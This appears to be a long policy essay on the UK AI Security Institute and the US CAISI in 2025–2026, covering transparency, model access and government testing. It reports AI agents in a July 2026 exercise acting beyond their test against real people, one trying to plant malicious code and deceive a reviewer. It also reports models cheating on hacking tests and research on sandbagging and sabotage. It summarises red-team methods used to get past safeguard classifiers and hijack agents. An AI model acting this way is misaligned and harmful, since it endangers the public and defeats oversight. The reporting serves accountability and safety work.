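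Other work has a weaker connection to security, or none. In February 2026 the institute and the government's Future of Work Unit published a pilot study of whether AI makes people more productive at workplace tasks. In April it reported that the way people phrase their questions affects how much a model flatters them. In June it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. The test covers five languages in text and speech. The Trends Report also found that more than a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

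The institute expanded its work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. In late 2025 it tested three Claude models for signs of misalignment and compared ten methods of detecting a model that underperforms on purpose. In April 2026 it described how it tests whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. In July it reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

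The institute also funds outside research on alignment through a grant programme, the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the programme chose its first 60 projects, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million. Academics and companies outside the institute have fewer reasons to withhold their results than the institute does.

The AI Security Institute's research stayed broad after the renaming, except on bias. The institute still describes its goal on its website as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial," although it also says that it evaluates risks to "national security and public safety."

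### The July 2026 incident

In its *Incident Report* (2026), the AI Security Institute disclosed a failure of its own during a hacking exercise. AI agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but between 25 and 28 July 2026 some of them instead acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

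| Date, 2026 | What the institute did |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Noticed unusual data transfers, ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models |
| 4 August | Published an account of the incident and a technical report |
| 28 September | Reported that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models |
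| 1 October | Reported on its security changes and resumed most testing |
| 23 October | Published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did |

The institute went public a week after discovering the problem. It named both models, although it relied on both developers for access. It also acknowledged that its staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was common in such tests, and that they had no system for monitoring the runs live. In some runs, staff had set up the task wrongly, so that going beyond it appeared to be the only way to succeed. The institute admitted that it had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the 35-page technical report sets out five possible contributing factors.

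This is the best evidence that the security framing did not make the institute secretive by habit. An agency that routinely classified its failures would not have published this one within a week. But the institute could hardly have kept the incident completely secret. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and had contacted members of the public. The institute had to tell GitHub and the other people affected, and any of them could have gone to the press. An incident confined to the institute's own computers would test its openness more, but outsiders might never hear of one.

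The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs the tests and the systems they run on. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three. It called this the first phase of the work and said it could now resume most of its testing.

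Readers have only the institute's own account of the quality of these changes. In August it said it planned to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conduct an independent review, and that the two were still settling the review's scope. By 26 October the institute had not announced a finished review on its blog.

### Ties to the intelligence agencies and the armed forces

The closest personal link is Adam Beaumont, who was GCHQ's chief AI officer before he became the institute's interim director. He wrote in December 2025 that he had joined only a few months earlier. He still held the post in May 2026, but by September Henry de Zoete was director. The head of GCHQ had only advised the body since 2023, whereas Beaumont's appointment put someone from the agency in charge of what it tested and published.

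The New York Times reported that the institute drew its staff from the intelligence agencies as well as from universities and technology companies. The AI Security Institute says its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from "the national security community." It does not say how many came from the agencies, so it is unclear whether their share grew after the renaming.

The institute published no less under Beaumont than before, releasing the Trends Report, the *Science* study and its findings on Mythos. He may have held back other results that a director from a university would have released, but no one can tell from the public record whether he did.

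Beaumont also gave the best official glimpse of the institute's private work. He wrote that the institute ran several exercises and briefings in 2025 with national security partners and across government, to help officials plan for new AI abilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. He listed this among the year's ten achievements and quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on the need to think about the future of "defending the realm." He did not name the partners or describe the exercises.

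The NCSC, GCHQ's cyber defence arm, is the security partner that appears most often in the institute's public work. In September 2025 the two published a post on reporting weaknesses in AI safeguards, borrowing methods the computer industry uses for software flaws. In the spring of 2026 the institute shared joint work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI. After the July incident, the NCSC helped the institute strengthen its security. These are ordinary tasks for a cyber defence agency, and two of the three produced public material.

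Kyle had announced that the institute would work with Dstl, the defence laboratory, on dual-use science, but no title or summary on the blog mentions Dstl or LASR, the joint laboratory for AI security research. The work with Dstl may be secret, or there may be little of it. Khlaaf's fear that the institute would approve AI systems for the armed forces too easily is also hard to check, because no public document shows the institute assessing a system for military use.

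The institute employs both cleared and uncleared people, so it has to keep its most sensitive work from many of its researchers. This also limits how far colleagues can check that work.

Almost nothing is known about the institute's classified findings. The New York Times reported that it keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. "Private" need not mean classified, and research shared with companies is less likely to be classified. Secret information can also go into the tests themselves. In October 2024, before its renaming, the institute argued that state testers are uniquely able to use information in their tests that helps them judge national security risks. If some of that information is secret, a test built on it may have to be secret too, even when the result is reassuring.

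### What outsiders cannot see

The government has published its general agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on its website, as the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer in March 2026 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). These memoranda are statements of cooperation. The one with Anthropic sets no terms on publication, so it leaves open whether the company may see a test report in advance, ask for cuts or delay its release.

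The institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and build the leading models, according to The New York Times. They therefore lack some of the same information about these systems that the public lacks.

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives the public a right to request government records, and it covers the institute as part of a government department. But the Act exempts information that comes from GCHQ or relates to it. Officials can use this exemption even if the information is unclassified, and they do not have to weigh the public interest first. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the exemption can cover joint work between the NCSC and the institute. Closer ties can therefore reduce what the public is entitled to see even if the institute's own policy does not change. Other exemptions protect national security, information that companies gave in confidence,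 and commercial interests.

Members of Parliament can ask questions that the public cannot, but they have had trouble getting a meeting. On 7 September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete asking him to arrange one urgently. The committee had first asked in July and had waited almost two months for confirmation. The institute had a busy summer, and a slow reply is weak evidence of secrecy, but the delay came in the weeks when Parliament had most reason to ask about the incident.

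### Access, legal powers and the directors' letter

Britain's access to unreleased models had always depended on the companies, and in September 2026 it began to look fragile. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had released a new model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the institute for testing. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not explain its decision to ITPro.

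The government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with industry, "including Anthropic," and pointed out that it had carried out pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter in the Commons with Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. In his answers on AI that day, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security," according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

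On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading AI companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the companies restored access after 17 days, and conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

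The institute does not appear to have softened its findings or published fewer of them that autumn, although its position gave it a strong motive to please the companies it tests. It published its unflattering result on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's report, and its analysis of Mythos 5 in October. The institute's frankness in August could conceivably have made Anthropic less willing to share Mythos 5.1, but no public evidence connects the two.

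By then many people were calling for legislation. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the writer Oli Ritchie called on a Burnham government to deliver the "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI developers that Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto. Ritchie argued that Mythos had shown the dangers were no longer hypothetical. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, still chair of the Commons science committee, asked in a letter on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were enough and what rules required companies to report such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

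Narayan, by then the minister for AI, did not commit himself. He wrote to another committee chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

Byrne's committee made the most detailed case for new powers. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, the committee wrote, does not guarantee early access to models or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Among the ten gaps it found in British policy were:

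- no legal power to obtain models for testing
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's release
- too little protection for whistleblowers

Several of these directly affect openness. The institute chose to report its own incident in August, whereas a legal duty would require companies in the same position to report theirs. Independent checks would also give the public something to compare with a company's own system card.

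The committee itself noted, however, that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily force an American company to send an unreleased model to London against the US government's wishes, which was the problem in September. Compulsory testing might also lead companies to withdraw some of the informal help they now give the institute.

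The institute has not publicly asked for such powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, the AI Security Institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to work with them on good practice that could later become formal technical standards. The headline of Taylor's article for the magazine The House that month was a question about whether the institute was "still fit for purpose" (Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*).

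Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that the institute rely less on early access to models. They proposed that it help build a British industry of independent testers by setting requirements that an accreditation body could use to certify firms. They also wanted it to do more research on subjects such as tracing the actions of AI agents. No foreign government could stop this work, and it would tend to produce public standards and methods, but the British government would not learn from it what an unreleased American model can do.

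On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister about the dangers of AI. Their main concern in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was losing control of it. They warned that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so AI that improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They believed that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee them, though they stressed that they were "highly uncertain." They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

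The letter was originally a briefing for Burnham alone. He asked the institute to publish it the next day, when he quoted it to a parliamentary committee. It is some of the plainest public advice the institute has given a prime minister, and the government had left its main subject out of the press release on the renaming. The timing also shows how much the publication of such advice depends on the minister who receives it.

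Burnham responded with a plan for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants governments and the public to hear about the risks, developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check the developers' work. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. The government's Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but he announced no legal power to make them accept it.

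## The US center's move into classified testing, September 2025 to June 2026

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was a civilian testing body, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told it to lead unclassified evaluations. By May 2026 it had agreements with leading AI developers that supported tests in classified environments. In June President Trump ordered a secret test of models' hacking abilities and assigned three other agencies to design it. A week later, according to press reports, administration officials told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it tested.

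### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that the center inherited from the US AI Safety Institute did not provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The center later renegotiated both agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. In May 2026 a spokesperson said the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The spokesperson did not say when the terms had changed or what the new terms were.

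The companies told the public more about the testing than the center did. On 12 September 2025, each company published an account of its work with the US center and the UK institute.

The main American result in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) was an attack on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and web browser for its user. The center's staff found two new security flaws in the product. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an agent-hijacking attack, which relies on hidden instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems open to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

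The British testers instead examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Between May and August 2025 they sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. They had advantages a real attacker would lack. For example, they could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Testers got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had reviewed the material. They also split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless, and built software that turned a weak attack into a universal jailbreak. One attack encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them, which led Anthropic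 to redesign the structure of its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic credited the American and British testers together, so its account does not show which government's testers found which flaws.

These accounts are good evidence that government testing made widely used products safer, but the companies wrote them, mostly about problems they had already fixed. OpenAI said the center had been testing its models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities for more than a year, but gave no results.

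NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a three-paragraph note of 25 September, added almost nothing of its own and referred readers to the two companies' websites. Five days later the center published its report on DeepSeek, so Americans could read their government's own findings on Chinese models but had to rely on the developers for news about American ones.

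### Mythos and the search for software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. It let about 40 organizations use the model, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

An attacker who finds a software flaw before defenders repair it can use it to break in. Finding serious flaws used to take scarce experts a long time, which limited how many either side could find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, reportedly fixed about 270 bugs with the help of Mythos and other AI models (Uren 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*). Mozilla stressed that the software it had built to direct the models mattered a great deal, and that it had also found many flaws with older models. Mythos was therefore part of a longer trend, but it was the model that got the attention of senior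 officials.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what such a model could do to banks. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive to these concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On 17 April an official said that Wiles would meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

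Contact needed reopening because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company had declined to give the armed forces unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security." Yet the NSA, part of Hegseth's department, was reportedly using Mythos. The agency needed to know what an adversary could do with the model, and it could also use the model for its own work.

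Mythos gave the administration a stronger reason to want models tested before release, because AI-assisted hacking was now plainly one of the "demonstrable risks" Lutnick had told the center to concentrate on. It also strengthened the case for giving the testing to agencies that know far more about hacking than a standards body does. President Biden's 2024 memorandum had split the cyber tests between the NSA and the civilian institute. In 2026 officials began to argue over whether the civilian body should still be in charge.

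### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the center. Axios reported that he was out of the job after four days.

The department gave a milder account. Officials told Mitchell that Burns was still in the onboarding process when the department "decided to move in a different direction," and they thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Both accounts can be true, since a new employee is usually still onboarding in the first week. On 23 April a spokesman said the new director would be Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

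Accounts differ on why Burns left. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, relayed a *Washington Post* report that he had to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The department did not publicly give that reason.

Governments can manage the obvious conflict of interest that arises when an official tests a company he has just left. Most people with experience of building frontier models got it at the companies that build them, and the British institute had hired senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the *Post* is right, the trouble was one company's quarrel with the administration, which is a poor basis for staffing a body meant to judge every company by the same standard.

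### The agreements of 5 May 2026

On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) described them as fulfilling the administration's July 2025 pledge to check companies' models for national-security risks. Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with the British institute the same day. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* said both agreements would cover tests of the company's frontier models and their safeguards.

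NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official description of how the center worked with developers, including three details relevant to secrecy.

First, developers "frequently" gave the center models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic had already supplied unprotected versions by September 2025. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if it has that knowledge. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards to find out what an attacker could get after breaking them. Such a version would be dangerous if stolen, so the testers have to guard it closely.

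Evaluators from across government could take part in the tests and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group that the center had chaired since 2024. A company that signed with the Commerce Department was therefore also opening its models to people from other agencies, possibly including the taskforce's defense and intelligence members.

The agreements also supported testing in classified environments, which are buildings and computer networks that the government has approved for secret information. Testers there can ask a model questions drawn from secret material, such as the design of nuclear weapons, and compare its answers with what the government knows. The results will often be secret too, because they could reveal what was in the questions.

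NIST did not say whether the center had already run any classified tests, or who would lead them. In November 2026, the center was still tasked with leading unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's later name. The center most likely takes part in classified tests led by agencies such as the NSA or the Energy Department, while continuing to lead the unclassified ones.

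### More than 40 evaluations, five public reports

NIST also disclosed that the center had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. The center had not published most of them. NIST's announcements up to that day include five reports devoted to testing named models, two of them from before the center was renamed.

| Published | Models tested | Developer | Tested before release? |
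|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Yes |
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | No |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | No |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | No |

The public could therefore read about at most one evaluation in eight. The share may be much smaller, because NIST gave the figure of more than 40 evaluations while describing work under agreements with developers, and the center tested the Chinese models without such agreements. If those tests are not part of the total, the public reports cover only two of the evaluations, both from 2024. In the 11 months after the renaming, the center published three reports on Chinese models, which included American models for comparison, and none devoted to an American model.

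The comparison is rough because NIST did not define "evaluation", and the total could include brief repeat tests of successive versions of one model. Companies had also described some of the work in their own documents. In early 2026 the center published on methods, including guidance on the statistics of evaluations and a review of how organizations monitor AI systems after release. But even before anyone reportedly told it to stop, the center had said very little about the American models it had special access to, though it was open about how to test and what it found in foreign products.

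The lack of publication did not require classification, because neither the center's mandate nor the original agreements included a duty to publish. A developer whose model is months from release also has a strong commercial interest in not disclosing the findings.

### The deleted announcement

The center took the announcement down after only a few days, on Friday 8 May, according to Uren. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led to an error message on Monday and later to the center's home page. Reuters could not establish why the page was removed, and the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately answer its questions.

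The only explanation for the page's removal comes from anonymous sources. Uren cites a *Washington Post* report that it came down because of "sensitivity" at the White House. The sensitivity could have been about details on the page, such as the unprotected models, or about the politics. On 4 May, the day before the announcement, journalists reported that the administration was considering a review of new models before release. By 7 May, Uren writes, officials were distancing themselves from tighter regulation. A press release about government testing that week could have given the impression that the White House had already settled its policy, when it had not.

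The political explanation fits better, because the deletion could not have kept the agreements secret. News organizations had already reported them, and NIST had e-mailed the opening paragraphs to its subscribers. Reuters did not report any change to the agreements. But the deletion removed the government's own statement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, which made it harder for the public to learn how much testing went on.

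### The dispute over who should test

By mid-May a dispute within the administration had become public, mostly through anonymous sources. Commerce Department officials were fighting national security aides over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a larger role in evaluating AI models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quotes one person who called it a "knife fight."

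Much of the pressure came from Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. In late April his office held two meetings with companies and trade groups about Mythos and similar models. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), his office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. That would have overlapped with the center's recent agreement to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it.

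Cairncross also proposed an evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Uren thought this made a good deal of sense because those agencies know so much about hacking and national security. But he pointed out that the Commerce Department's center had a head start in staff and equipment, and that advanced AI poses dangers well outside the NSA's expertise, including chemical and biological weapons. He concluded that the intelligence agencies should help assess models but not control the process.

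His argument about expertise is sound, but he did not discuss publication. An intelligence agency keeps its findings secret by default, while a standards agency ordinarily publishes its work, so moving the tests from one to the other would change what the public learns even if the testers, questions and results stayed the same.

In a separate dispute, Bessent thought Cairncross was responding too slowly to the danger Mythos posed to banks and other critical infrastructure, and the two disagreed over which of them was responsible for what, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, Axios reported in June.

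On 21 May Trump postponed an executive order on AI testing, hours before he was due to sign it. CyberScoop reported that the draft would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns cyber defense. Under Section 2, for example, the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse that finds and checks software flaws and helps distribute fixes. Section 3 covers the testing of new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

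The opening paragraph gives three agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the testing system, and lists the officials they must consult. Clause (a) adds a second list of officials to consult on the most important decision.

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the secret test and the access scheme | The Treasury; the NSA, for the Pentagon; CISA, for Homeland Security | The national cyber director, for the White House chief of staff; the president's science adviser; the director of NIST, for the Commerce Department |
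| Decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The national cyber director; the science adviser; the director of CISA; other Pentagon officials as appropriate |

The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in the design and is not on the second list. The order does not mention the center, which Lutnick had made industry's "primary point of contact" for testing a year earlier. Cairncross had reportedly wanted the Director of National Intelligence to have a part in the testing, which the order does not provide for. But it gives the most important decision to the NSA, which is itself an intelligence agency.

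It may also have ended up with most of the work, because the Treasury is not a testing agency and CISA was badly weakened. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

**Clause (a)** requires "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models." The agencies are to use it to set a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not define the threshold or the capabilities a model would need to cross it. If the threshold is also classified, developers will not know in advance what it is.

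The test covers only hacking. Officials were also worried about biological and chemical weapons, but the order does not create a classified test for them or require the center to stop testing for them.

The same clause requires the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate." This is the only provision in section 3 for telling anyone outside government what the tests find. It does not mention the public or define "researchers," which could mean university scientists or only people with a security clearance. It is also unclear who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd, in a letter published on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), took this to be the NSA director's decision. That reading is possible, but the text assigns the director only the decision about covered frontier models, and the sentence on sharing applies to all three agencies,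 so they could instead decide jointly.

**Clause (b)** tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model, and could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would jointly choose "trusted partners" to get early access, so that organizations such as banks and power companies can fix their systems before attackers get the same tool.

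The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to the other trusted partners, which would normally precede public release. For a model like Mythos, which Anthropic released to about 40 organizations it had chosen, the government would see the model before those organizations did and would help choose them.

The clause also provides for appropriate protection of developers' secrets, including "nondisclosure requirements." Results from the new system may therefore stay unpublished both because the process is classified and because the agencies may have promised the company not to disclose them. Even if a result were later declassified, such a promise could still keep it unpublished.

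**Clause (c)** bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that this arrangement leaves gaps if major developers stay out, if the agencies define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also points out that sensitive model details collected on federal computers would be an attractive target for attackers.

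The ban applies only to powers under section 3, and within two weeks of the signing Lutnick used other authority to impose export controls on Anthropic. The dispute led to the takedown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Axios described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other companies. Developers deciding in June 2026 whether to join the framework therefore had reason to doubt how voluntary it was.

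Trump's order classified a new process for testing hacking abilities, but it did not classify the center's existing work, withdraw its power to issue reports or cancel the Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate." The center could have kept testing models with public benchmarks and releasing the scores without breaking the order.

Three days later Trump issued a related directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to the agencies' staff. This order also applied to the agency that decided which models were dangerous enough to need special handling. The NSA and others were also to help companies protect their data centers and technology, which could include joint testing.

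### The reported directive to stop publishing

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to the summary of the article in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

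The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources for the instruction and for Cairncross's part in it. The administration did not publish the instruction, so it is unclear whether the officials put it in writing, what kinds of report it covered or when it would end. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, the only official who spoke on the record, neither confirmed nor denied it. She told the *Journal* that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The White House and the center did not immediately respond to Gizmodo.

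Some later evidence supports the report. Budd took it seriously enough to write to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, though his letter cites only the *Journal*. In November an Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the center as having stopped publishing its research. The center did, however, release a few assessments of Chinese models after June. Officials probably gave an instruction of this kind, but its exact terms are less certain.

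By the *Journal*'s account, officials told a civilian agency to withhold unclassified work, which leaves no formal marking for anyone to challenge. Nobody reported that they had classified the center's existing findings. The instruction was meant to be temporary, but putting an order into effect has no clear end point, because the agencies were to finish designing the new system by 1 August and would then have to run it indefinitely.

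The officials were reportedly concerned that advanced models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Those concerns give some support for a pause. A foreign government could use public scores to identify which American model was most worth stealing. And if the center published hacking scores while the NSA was setting a secret threshold, outsiders might be able to infer roughly where it lay from which models received special treatment.

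But the center's recent publications carried little of this risk. All three of its reports since the renaming were about Chinese models that anyone could download, and a foreign government could run the public benchmarks on them itself. The British institute had also published its findings on Mythos's hacking abilities, and any danger from those would remain even if the center published nothing. A narrower instruction to withhold hacking results on unreleased American models would have dealt with most of the danger and changed almost nothing, because the center was not publishing those results anyway.

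The dispute over who should test models offers another explanation. The *Journal* described the order as a victory for Bessent and Cairncross. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. If the center had kept issuing reports, it would have remained the public face of government testing while the Treasury, the NSA and CISA were still building a replacement. No source has said that this was the motive. Both explanations could be true, since officials who believed that model testing belonged with the security agencies would want those agencies to control the results.

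The companies had not publicly asked for the center to lose influence, and OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen it only a week earlier. The center kept working. Axios reported that Fall and Cairncross were holding separate technical meetings in Washington in mid-June.

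## The US center after the halt on public reports, June to December 2026

Administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports on its model tests, but by mid-September the center had published three more, all about Chinese models. Its last report devoted to an American model came out in December 2024, so its public record looks much the same before and after the instruction.

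Control of the testing changed more. The National Security Agency (NSA) took a key role in a new testing program whose rules the White House did not release. The center lost its director and changed its name. Two former officials say the White House asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

### What the center went on publishing

NIST lists three evaluations posted after the instruction. The table compares them with the center's last report before the instruction, published on 1 May, on DeepSeek V4 Pro. All four models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

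| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Moonshot AI | Z.ai |
| Published, 2026 | 1 May | 17 July | 23 July, updated 12 August | 17 September |
| Co-author | None | None | UK institute | None |
| Subjects | Included overall ability and price | Overall ability, hacking, hijacking, safeguards | Hacking | Hacking |
| Main finding | About eight months behind the best US models | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 | Well behind the best US models, ahead of GLM-5.2 | The strongest open-weight model at hacking |

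Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI completed its assessment of the model on 8 July and published it nine days later. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) has 21 pages, describes each benchmark and explains how the testers ran the model. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to make sure that their set-up was not lowering the model's scores.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that the center tried took control of an agent running on GLM-5.2. In 2025 the center had found DeepSeek's agents far easier to hijack than American ones.

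GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used well-known jailbreaks. But it never refused when they asked it to build a working attack without stating a harmful purpose.

The center's figures also suggest that China was catching up. In May the center estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch reported. GLM-5.2 came out six months after the American model it matched overall, and four months after the one it matched in hacking. These estimates are rough and cover different models. But an administration that only wanted to advertise an American lead had little reason to publish them.

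The next report was quicker and narrower. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later. In one test, ExploitBench, a model receives a version of part of the Chrome browser with a known flaw and must build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

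The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended business network by itself once someone had given it initial access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicized the report as evidence that the United States still led.

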